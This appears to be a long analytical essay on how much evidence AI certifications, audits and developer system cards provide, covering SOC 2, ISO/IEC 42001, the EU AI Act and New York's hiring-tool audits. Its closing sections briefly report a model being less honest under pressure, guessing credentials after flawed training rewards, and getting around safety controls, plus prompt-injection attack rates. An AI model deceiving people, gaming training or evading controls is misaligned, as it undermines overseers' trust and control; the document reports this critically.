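### The likelihood ratio of a badge

Let an audit pass fit systems with probability *s* and unfit ones with probability *f*, its false pass rate. Let the vendor's website show a badge with probability *a* if the system passed and *b* if it did not. A fit system can then come to have a badge in two ways. It may pass and the vendor displays the badge, which has probability *sa*, or it may not pass and a badge appears anyway, which has probability (1 − *s*)*b*. The same reasoning gives *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b* for an unfit system. Dividing one by the other gives the badge's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the badge is if the system is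 fit than if it is unfit:

```
        s·a + (1 - s)·b
LR  =  -----------------
        f·a + (1 - f)·b
```

Courts face the same kind of problem when a witness reports a fact that is only a clue. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, call this cascaded or hierarchical inference and develop formulas for the probative value of such evidence.

The formula assumes that each link does better than chance, so *s* is greater than *f* and *a* is greater than *b*. It also assumes that the badge depends on fitness only through the audit result, so among systems that passed, fit and unfit ones are equally likely to show a badge, and the same holds among those that did not pass. For simplicity, it assumes that every vendor has had an audit, which leaves out the question of who chooses to seek one.

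Under these assumptions the ratio has two ceilings. One is *a*/*b*. The top line of the formula is a weighted average of *a* and *b*, so it cannot be more than *a*, and the bottom line is another weighted average of the same two numbers, so it cannot be less than *b*. The other ceiling is *s*/*f*, the likelihood ratio of the audit result itself. To see this, multiply out the claim that LR ≤ *s*/*f*:

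```
f·[s·a + (1 - s)·b]  ≤  s·[f·a + (1 - f)·b]
        f·(1 - s)·b  ≤  s·(1 - f)·b
                f·b  ≤  s·b
```

The last line holds because *f* is less than *s*. The two sides are equal only if *b* is zero, meaning no badge ever appears without a pass.

The *s*/*f* ceiling is a modern version of Locke's rule about the first original. The *a*/*b* ceiling is less obvious and worse for auditors, because poor control over who shows a badge limits the badge's value however good the audit was.

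### The clinic's badge in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of scribes on the market are fit, the audit passes 90% of fit scribes and 10% of unfit ones, and 99% of vendors that pass display the badge.

Of 1,000 scribes, 700 are fit, and 630 of those pass. Of the 300 unfit scribes, 30 pass. A manager who knows for certain that a scribe passed can therefore be about 95% confident that the scribe is fit (630 out of 660). In odds, the manager starts at 7 to 3, multiplies by *s*/*f*, which is 9, and gets 21 to 1.

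The manager sees only the badge, though. If 5% of the vendors that failed show one anyway, about 627 fit scribes and 43 unfit ones carry it, and the manager's confidence should be about 94%, so hardly anything is lost. If half the vendors that failed show one, about 659 fit scribes and 165 unfit ones carry it, and confidence falls to 80%, just 10 points above where it was before the manager looked at the website.

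In the second case, even an audit that never made a mistake would raise the figure only from 80% to 82%, because the likelihood ratio cannot exceed *a*/*b*, which is 0.99/0.5, or about 2. Reducing *b* to 5% without changing the audit would raise the figure to 94%. On these numbers, a scheme that has money for either longer audits or policing its logo should spend it on the policing.

Fabricated reports, carelessness and loose wording all increase *b*. A vendor may leave an old badge up after failing its latest audit, or show one it earned for another product. If a vendor says only that its product was "audited", which does not imply a pass, *b* may be nearly as large as *a*. If the two are equal, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim gives the manager no evidence.

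The result also depends on how many scribes meet the requirement in the first place. When few do, even an accurate audit passes many that don't. If only one scribe in ten meets a more demanding requirement, a pass known for certain raises the manager's confidence to 50%, and a badge with *b* at 5% raises it to only 41%.

### When confirmation dwindles

These results are instances of a more general theorem. Evidence confirms a claim, in the usual philosophical sense, if it makes the claim more probable. Confirmation does not always pass along a chain. Roche and Shogenji's *Dwindling Confirmation* gives the example of a card drawn from an ordinary pack. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is a red jack, and learning that it is a red jack raises the probability that it is a diamond, but learning that it is a heart rules out its being a diamond.

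Confirmation does pass along the chain if each step screens off what came before. For the clinic, this means that once the manager knows whether the scribe passed, the badge has no further bearing on whether the scribe is fit. Roche and Shogenji prove that, under this condition, confirmation also gets weaker with every step, provided that each statement confirms the next and no statement entails a neighbouring one. Philosophers disagree about how to measure confirmation, but the theorem holds on all thirteen measures that Roche and Shogenji list.

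The likelihood ratio is one of the thirteen. When *b* is one half, the badge has a likelihood ratio of 1.98 for the claim that the scribe passed but only 1.71 for the claim that the scribe is fit. The data-processing inequality in information theory is a related result, but it concerns the average over all messages that might arrive, whereas the theorem applies to the particular badge the manager sees.

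The theorem does not specify how much confirmation is lost. The loss may be slight, and its apparent size depends partly on the measure. On one measure, which divides the new probability by the old, two links that each score about 100,000 can make a chain that scores 1.01. Another measure, Z, scores supporting evidence by the share of the original doubt it removes, and a chain's score is the product of its links' scores. Hooper's rule is therefore right if his "certainty" means Z. In the clinic with the loose badge, a pass removes 85% of the manager's doubt about the scribe, and the badge removes 39% of the doubt about the pass. The badge therefore removes about 33% of the doubt about the scribe, or about 10 of the original 30 percentage points, which raises the manager's confidence from 70% to 80%.

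Screening-off can fail, and the direction of the failure matters. Vendors of unfit scribes may be more willing than others to show an unearned badge. If 20% of unfit scribes that fail carry a badge, compared with 5% of fit ones that fail, the manager's confidence drops from 94% to 88%. Roche and Shogenji prove that confirmation still dwindles in cases like this, where any further bearing the later evidence has on the claim is negative.

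A failure in the other direction can help the manager. Suppose the certifier acts on clinics' complaints, so that only half the unfit scribes that passed still have their badge. With *b* back at 5% for everyone, the likelihood ratio is 9.4, slightly more than the 9 for the original pass. The ceiling of *s*/*f* no longer applies, because the badge now also reflects evidence that did not go through the audit. Locke's rule still holds, but the badge now has both the audit and the clinics' complaints as originals.

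### A second certificate

Vendors often show several marks, and two naturally feel safer than one. Hooper also had a rule for combining reports. If two people separately report the same thing, each with five sixths of certainty, the second supplies five sixths of the missing sixth, for a total of 35/36. By the same rule, ten chains that had each decayed to a half would together give 1023/1024.

The statistician Karl Pearson defended the rule on the grounds that the report is false only if every witness lies, so one can multiply the probabilities of their lying. Earman replies that one could just as well multiply the probabilities of their telling the truth, which gives 25/36, less than for a single witness. Laplace's formula gives 25/26 for two agreeing witnesses to a fact that was as likely as not before they testified. It also shows that the ten worn-out chains provide no evidence even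 if they all agree, because on a yes-or-no question of this kind, a report with a probability of one half is no more informative than a coin toss.

The likelihood ratios from two auditors' reports can be multiplied if, among fit scribes, one auditor's verdict gives no clue to the other's, and the same is true among unfit scribes. Two good auditors who are independent in this sense will still often agree, because both are responding to the same scribe. In the clinic example, two independent passes give a combined ratio of 9 × 9 = 81, which raises the manager's confidence that the scribe is fit from 70% to about 99.5%.

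Now suppose the second certifier reads the first one's report, checks nothing, and issues its own certificate. Given the first pass, this certificate is equally likely whether the scribe is fit or unfit, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the manager's confidence stays at 95%. Philosophers of expertise make the same argument about an expert's followers. If they repeat whatever the expert believes, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the expert's word. A follower who agrees with the expert only some of the time also adds none, if they are as likely to agree when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right.

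| What the manager knows | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 70% | Confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge, *b* = 0.5 | 1.7 | 80% | 16% |
| Badge, *b* = 0.05 | 6.2 | 94% | 41% |
| One pass | 9 | 95% | 50% |
| One pass, plus a certificate resting on it | 9 | 95% | 50% |
| Two independent passes | 81 | 99.5% | 90% |

Most pairs of certificates probably fall between the last two rows. If the second auditor copies the first auditor half the time and otherwise starts afresh, the second pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 instead of 9, and confidence rises to 97%. Laplace noted that agreement counts for much less when lying witnesses have been able to confer. Auditors who never speak to each other may also share errors, because they use the same checklist or because the vendor picked the records they both read.

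Independent witnesses need not be very reliable. Earman shows that enough of them can make a claim as probable as one likes, provided the claim was not impossible to begin with and each witness is more likely to assert it when it is true than when it is false. Approval from one auditor who passes 90% of fit scribes and 60% of unfit ones is weak evidence. If ten such auditors, all independent, passed a scribe, the clinic manager could be 99% confident that it was fit. But ten auditors of AI scribes who were independent in this sense would be hard to find, so a manager should not judge a scribe by how many certification logos it has.

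### Where real figures could come from

The Ontario audit of AI scribes comes close to giving a value for *b*. Supply Ontario's list works as a kind of badge, and 11 of its 20 vendors got onto it without submitting the required third-party documents. *b* is instead the share of all applicants without those documents that got onto the list, so calculating it also requires the number that the agency rejected. If it rejected none, *b* was 1. If it rejected another 11, *b* was one half. A buyer can't calculate *b* because only the approved applications are visible to buyers.

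A certifier with a public register could estimate *a* by checking how many of its certified vendors display the mark. An outsider who checked every website displaying the mark against the register would learn how many marks had no certificate behind them. That number is useful, but again it is not quite *b*.

*s* and *f* are harder, because somebody has to know which systems are fit. One method is to plant known faults in test systems, submit them for audit, and count how many pass. Laplace suggested another, for courts, that does not require anyone to know the truth. If three judges decide independently and each is right with the same probability *p*, they will be unanimous in a fraction *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³ of cases. If they are unanimous half the time, *p* is about 0.79, assuming they are right more often than wrong. A unanimous verdict is then about 98% likely to be correct.

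The same calculation works for two auditors. If they examine the same scribes without conferring and agree on 82% of them, each is right about 90% of the time, as in the clinic example. However, the calculation counts every agreement as evidence of accuracy. Two auditors who read the same forty records, chosen by the vendor, would agree on nearly everything, so their calculated accuracy would be high whether or not they were right.

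## What a certificate covers and what it leaves out

The calculations so far treated a scribe as either fit or unfit. An auditor needs a more definite requirement to check the scribe against. Whoever writes that requirement decides, before the audit starts, what a pass can mean.

Suppose a clinic wants an AI scribe whose notes rarely include drugs that nobody mentioned. One possible requirement is that at most five notes contain this error in a test on 5,000 recorded consultations. Another is that the vendor follows a written procedure for finding and correcting such errors. A vendor that diligently logs 200 of these errors a week could meet the second requirement but fail the first, while one with an excellent model and no procedures could meet only the first.

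The first requirement concerns the product's behaviour, and the second concerns the vendor's management system, meaning the policies, roles and records it uses to run its work. The clinic can learn more about the notes from a test result than from a management certificate, but the result covers only one version of the scribe and one kind of recording. The certificate may still be worth something after the vendor changes the model. Both badges on the vendor's website, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, are mainly about management.

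### What the two badges examine

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria for SOC 2 in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add any of the others. The vendor also writes its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they satisfy the criteria.

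A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. If a vendor's rule is that departing engineers lose access to patient recordings within a day, a Type I auditor considers whether the rule and the procedures behind it are designed to achieve that. A Type II auditor also checks when access ended for a sample of engineers who left during the year. Type II is therefore much better evidence, but a badge that reads only "SOC 2" shows neither the type nor the auditor's opinion, which can be qualified, meaning that the auditor found some of the criteria unmet.

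Processing integrity comes closest to what a doctor would call accuracy, since it concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. For a scribe, this might mean that every recording produces a note and that the note goes into the right patient's file. A vendor could also add a control that requires clinicians to check a sample of notes each month. The auditor would then test whether the checks took place, but would not test the notes themselves.

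SOC 2's focus on security reflects who wanted the reports. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, SOC 2 spread because large corporate buyers began to demand independent evidence of security from their suppliers, though no law required it. Those buyers were worried about their data. A clinic is too, but it also has to worry about what the notes contain.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies specifically to AI. To be certified, an organisation must define which of its activities its management system covers, adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and decide how to treat those risks. It must also monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must state which it applies and justify leaving out the rest.

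One of these controls requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems, using criteria it chooses itself. One vendor might release a scribe only if fewer than one note in a thousand contains an invented drug, while another accepts one in twenty. An auditor could ask the second vendor how it arrived at that figure and whether it had considered the harm to patients, but the standard sets no error rate for the auditor to apply. Neither badge requires an auditor to compare any notes with consultations, or to check whether the model gives dangerous advice.

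Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments for governing AI and rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" on assurance and "none" on impact. They wrote for the Digital Trust Council and propose a certification of outcomes, so they have some interest in finding this gap. But the rating fits what the standard requires, and they also call such process standards a usable baseline.

### Why audits drift towards paperwork

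In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power offered a general explanation for why auditors came to spend less time on an organisation's work and more on its own controls over that work. In Britain during the 1980s and early 1990s, auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Good teaching and good medicine are hard to check from outside, so organisations produced records, performance measures and internal control systems that auditors could check.

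Power described two ways audits can go wrong. An organisation may keep its audit paperwork separate from its real work, so that the audit changes very little. Staff may also reorganise their work too much around whatever the auditors count. Power argued that in both cases audits can reassure outsiders without giving them much information, and people who feel reassured ask fewer questions.

His argument applies well to AI scribes. An auditor can confirm in a morning that a vendor held its quarterly risk meetings. To check the scribe's notes, the auditor would need recordings, patients' permission and a clinician with time to listen. If buyers accept a badge based on either kind of audit, vendors will probably pay for the one that checks meetings.

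The usual defence of certifying processes is that sound processes predict sound products. Nobody can test a language model on everything a patient might say, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time the test report appears. A vendor that investigates complaints and tests each release should catch errors that outside testers did not anticipate. Critics of quality management joke that a maker of concrete life jackets could get a certificate as long as every jacket came out the same. This is a little unfair, because modern management standards also require a company to find out what its customers need.

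The strength of the defence depends on how much more common good management is among vendors of fit scribes than among vendors of unfit ones. Suppose 80% of vendors with fit scribes are well managed, and so are 50% of vendors with unfit ones. Even if the auditor judged management perfectly, a certificate would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 and would raise the clinic's confidence in a scribe from 70% to 79%. If only 20% of vendors with unfit scribes were well managed, the ratio would be 4 and the clinic's confidence would reach 90%. ISO/IEC 42001 is probably too new for anyone to know which case is closer to the truth. Until someone does, the defence supports using a management certificate alongside a product test, but not in place of one.

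### The CE mark and the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes both kinds of requirement on systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that markets the system under its own name, must have a quality management system. The system itself must have adequate documentation, data, logging and human oversight, and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no general accuracy figure, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use, so a buyer who wants to know how often a system is wrong can start there.

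A high-risk system has to be assessed before it goes on sale. The provider usually does this itself, but sometimes the assessor is a notified body, an outside organization designated by a member state.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider fully applied harmonised standards or the EU's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
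| Other listed uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

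In a self-assessment, the provider's staff compare their own quality system and technical file with the Act's requirements. They then sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark, and no outsider has to see the evidence first. The standard term for this is first-party attestation. Unlike a vendor making an ordinary promise, the provider takes legal responsibility for the declaration, and an authority can later demand the file and impose a fine.

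Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, though authorities can still show that the system does not meet them. ISO/IEC 42001 was not written for the EU AI Act, and a certificate against it does not by itself give a provider this presumption of conformity.

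The standards also affect who assesses a system. A biometrics provider cannot choose to assess itself if there is no suitable standard or common specification. Some product laws likewise let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets these manufacturers keep that option for products containing high-risk AI only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. Committees of engineers therefore decide part of what "appropriate" accuracy means, and their progress partly determines whether an outsider assesses the product.

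The European Union has delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. It attributed the delay to late standards and guidance and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. As of December 2026, the duties in force include bans on certain practices, rules for general-purpose models, a duty to support staff's AI literacy, and requirements to label some AI-generated content. The ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December. Providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to put them through a conformity assessment.

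Many systems will stay outside the rules even after the new dates. A hiring tool that first goes on sale before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider may also conclude that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted this way, so many hiring tools do not qualify.

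A CE mark on an AI product today probably refers to some other law, such as the rules on radio equipment or medical devices. The declaration of conformity lists the laws that apply. Under the AI Act, the mark will mean that the provider declares the system meets the requirements. If a notified body took part, its number will appear beside the mark. A mark without a number on a hiring tool will rest entirely on the provider's word. A number is a reason for more confidence but not a guarantee, since PIP's fraudulent breast implants also carried one.

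### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires hiring tools to undergo an independent bias audit each year. Employers covered by the law must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The audit measures how often a tool favours people of different sexes and races. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer may use a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the figure.

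For tools that give applicants a score, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. This can miss a large difference. Suppose 50 men and 50 women score above the median, but nine of the ten highest scorers are men, and the employer interviews only those ten. The published ratio would be a perfect 1, but the ratio of women to men interviewed would be one to nine. The law also leaves out age and disability, and the audit doesn't check whether the tool picks good workers, so a tool that scored applicants at random would do very well.

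The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one audit in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Such an audit can show only that the random numbers were fair, so it provides no evidence about the tool.

An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's worked example seems to merge all the data, which blurs the differences between jobs and even between employers. An applicant to a bank may therefore read figures that come mostly from an airline. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

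In practice, the employer decides whether a tool is covered. The law applies to software that uses machine learning to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses the same software. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that an employer is outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant part in decisions. An applicant cannot see how much weight a manager gave to a score.

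Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how this affected the law in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a keen job seeker might. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit report.

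Wright and colleagues were careful not to call these figures mass disobedience, because an employer without a report might have no such tool, might have decided that the law did not apply, or might be breaking it. They call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

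The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, however, people who worked for auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several auditing firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with bad results has a reason to risk the city's penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad audits, but their data fit that explanation. Good published ratios are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general, even if every auditor calculated correctly.

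Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier figure less than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%. Still, some employers do publish unflattering results.

Many of the better results may be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose the tool also assessed 50 people who had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case assumption for each group in turn and found that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge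 that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the figure was 28%.

People still treated the audits as proof that the tools had no problems. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from any bias. One auditor awarded "passes", although the law sets no pass mark. It passed even tools for which most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

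New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's findings, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". The details come from Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells the audits the law requires. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found hardly any problems. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, including problems with the quality of the audits and the auditors' independence. They also called the city's helpline posing as complainants. Most of the calls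 never reached the department, and the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review bias audits more thoroughly. It declined, however, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to do so, but the comptroller found that it did and that the department rarely used it.

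WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement from the department generally, now that it has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. Better reviews of published audits would still miss employers that publish nothing because they have decided the law does not apply to them. As long as the department waits for complaints, it will hear about those employers only from applicants, who may not know that a tool scored them.

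## What developers' own documents can establish

New York's law requires employers to publish an outside auditor's results, but for most AI systems, a buyer can read only what the maker has written. Besides model cards and system cards, developers publish risk reports, which assess the dangers of all their models together. Vendors' websites have trust pages that collect badges, security policies and promises about data. All of this is first-party testimony. Like Greco's job applicant, developers and vendors may well be truthful, but they gain from being believed.

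Developers that report benchmark scores have seldom said beforehand what score would have been too low, so much of what their documents contain is not attestation. Where thresholds do exist, the developer usually wrote them.

### From two pages to two hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) first proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. It had nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The analyses were to give separate results for different groups of people and different conditions. In a sample card for software that detects smiles, Mitchell and colleagues showed that when the software labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often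 than for other groups. They also wrote that nobody should use the software to detect emotions. A similar card for an AI scribe might list how often the scribe invents a drug when the patient has a strong accent or the room is noisy.

Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, and also recommended outside audits.

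Cards have since grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users.

| Section of the card | Subject | One of the findings |
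|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Training data, crowd workers, who ran the tests | Anthropic ran most of the tests itself |
| 2. Risk thresholds | Help with biological and chemical weapons; automation of AI research | The model falls short of the higher weapons threshold |
| 3. Cyber | Finding and exploiting software flaws | It beats the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost every test reported |
| 4. Safeguards | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias | It responds badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
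| 5. Agentic safety | Misuse of agents; hidden instructions planted in files and web pages | In one coding test, 9.26% of such attacks succeeded, or 2.05% with an added safeguard |
| 6. Alignment | Deception, cheating, escaping restrictions | It is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models |
| 7. Model welfare | The model's apparent preferences and distress | It has a mildly positive view of its circumstances |
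| 8. Capabilities | Coding, science, office work, health | It scores 62.1% on HealthBench Professional, against 63.3% for its predecessor |
| 9. Appendix | Interview questions; websites blocked during one test | |

The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Anthropic kept this order in its November card for the next version.

Model cards have changed in purpose as well as length. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether a model suited a particular job. Much of Anthropic's card concerns whether the model is too dangerous to release, which matters to everyone but does not help a clinic choose a scribe. If the clinic's vendor uses Fable 5.1, the card shows the manager how the model scored on a health benchmark, but not how often the vendor's scribe, with its own microphone settings and instructions, gets a drug wrong.

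The statements in a card also differ in what would happen if they were false. An outsider could expose some by repeating a test, others could get the developer fined, and for the rest the reader has only the developer's word.

### Statements that an outsider can check

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic reports a score of 55.8% for Fable 5.1. It also ran two older models, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which scored 52.3% and 42.0%. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists them at 51.8% and 44.5%, and these differences are within the expected noise. This agreement gives readers some reason to believe the Fable 5.1 score, since Anthropic produced it the same way.

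A claim that others can check deserves weight even before anyone checks it. Suppose a developer would publish a good score 95% of the time if it were true. If nobody could test the score, the developer might also publish it 70% of the time when it was false, so its publication would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. If rivals would soon expose a false score, the developer might publish one only 5% of the time, and the ratio would be 19.

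But reproducing a score does not show what it means, because a model can do well on a test if its training data included the questions. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility for ArXivMath, a set of problems drawn from papers posted in June 2026, the month the model's training data ends. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that none of the 13 companies they studied adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

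### Statements that carry a penalty

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes some statements legally risky. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a transparency report when they release such a model, with basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and comply with it. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these larger developers' transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of those risks, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card containing all the required information can serve as the transparency report. Developers may redact some material, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

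The same section of the code forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its own framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the same maximum applies to failures to publish.

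A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, and an even smaller share for the largest developers. A lawsuit could do more damage than the fine, because the state could demand internal documents and the case would be public. But someone has to discover the falsehood first, and Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that SB 53 does not require an independent audit. Outsiders may not even know whether the law covers a particular model, since that depends on training compute, which is among the things Wan and colleagues found companies least willing to disclose.

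The legislature's digest of California's *SB 53* (2025) describes a separate state law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission can fine those providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include answering its requests for information misleadingly. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

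An early dispute over SB 53 concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required for high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model did not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model.

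OpenAI judged the model's autonomy from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions, and according to Fortune, the company said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. So OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided whether it applied to the model. But the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the rule only because OpenAI had published it, and such an accusation is much harder to make against a developer that has made no public commitments.

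SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers events such as mass deaths and damage above $1 billion. A false claim about the accuracy of a scribe's notes would therefore not violate the statute, although it might violate ordinary consumer law.

### Statements backed only by the developer's word

Anthropic describes its training data as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, and says it conducts due diligence on the data. An outsider could not disprove this, partly because it gives so little detail. The same applies to the staff's impression that the new model is somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for diagnosing faults in Anthropic's systems. Such statements deserve about as much weight as any unsupported claim from an interested party.

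Some claims in the card are very hard to check, even if the developer may face a legal penalty for making them falsely. Anthropic concluded that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI research, but it withheld many of the measurements behind that conclusion because it considered them too sensitive. METR, an outside evaluator that later saw internal data, judged that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic made its case again in the November card, and Mowshowitz discussed it under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". A reader who can see neither the data nor a detailed account of it has little reason to side with the developer.

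A developer's admissions of fault are more credible than its favorable claims. Anthropic reports that some of its training exercises accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that the habit spread to other exercises. Nobody outside the company would have known otherwise. Laplace's witness was poor evidence that number 79 had been drawn because he had bet on it, but a witness who had bet against it would have no motive to name it falsely. A developer that reports an embarrassing fault is much like the second witness. However, a company might confess to small faults so that readers believe its denials of large ones, so an admission is good evidence for the fault itself and weaker evidence that the rest of the card is honest.

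Admissions also show why a biased author can be worth reading. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that the model got around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. An outsider would probably have to examine tens of thousands of outputs to see one case, and would first need access to them. Brundage and colleagues are right that public information rarely reveals whether a developer has softened or withheld bad findings, but often only the developer could have made those findings.

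### Choosing which true results to publish

A developer can mislead readers without writing anything false. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high ranking on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That ranking came from an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that Meta had not released. Meta mentioned this in its announcement. The version that people could download later ranked 32nd.

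Anthropic could have done something similar with Fable and Mythos. On Terminal-Bench, it published both Mythos's score of 60.9% and the score of the Fable version on general sale, which was about five points lower. The incentive was stronger on the coding test with hidden instructions. Safety filters diverted 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was more vulnerable to the attacks. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. "No successful attacks on Fable 5.1" would have been literally true, but Anthropic published the 9.26% attack success rate for the product as customers receive it.

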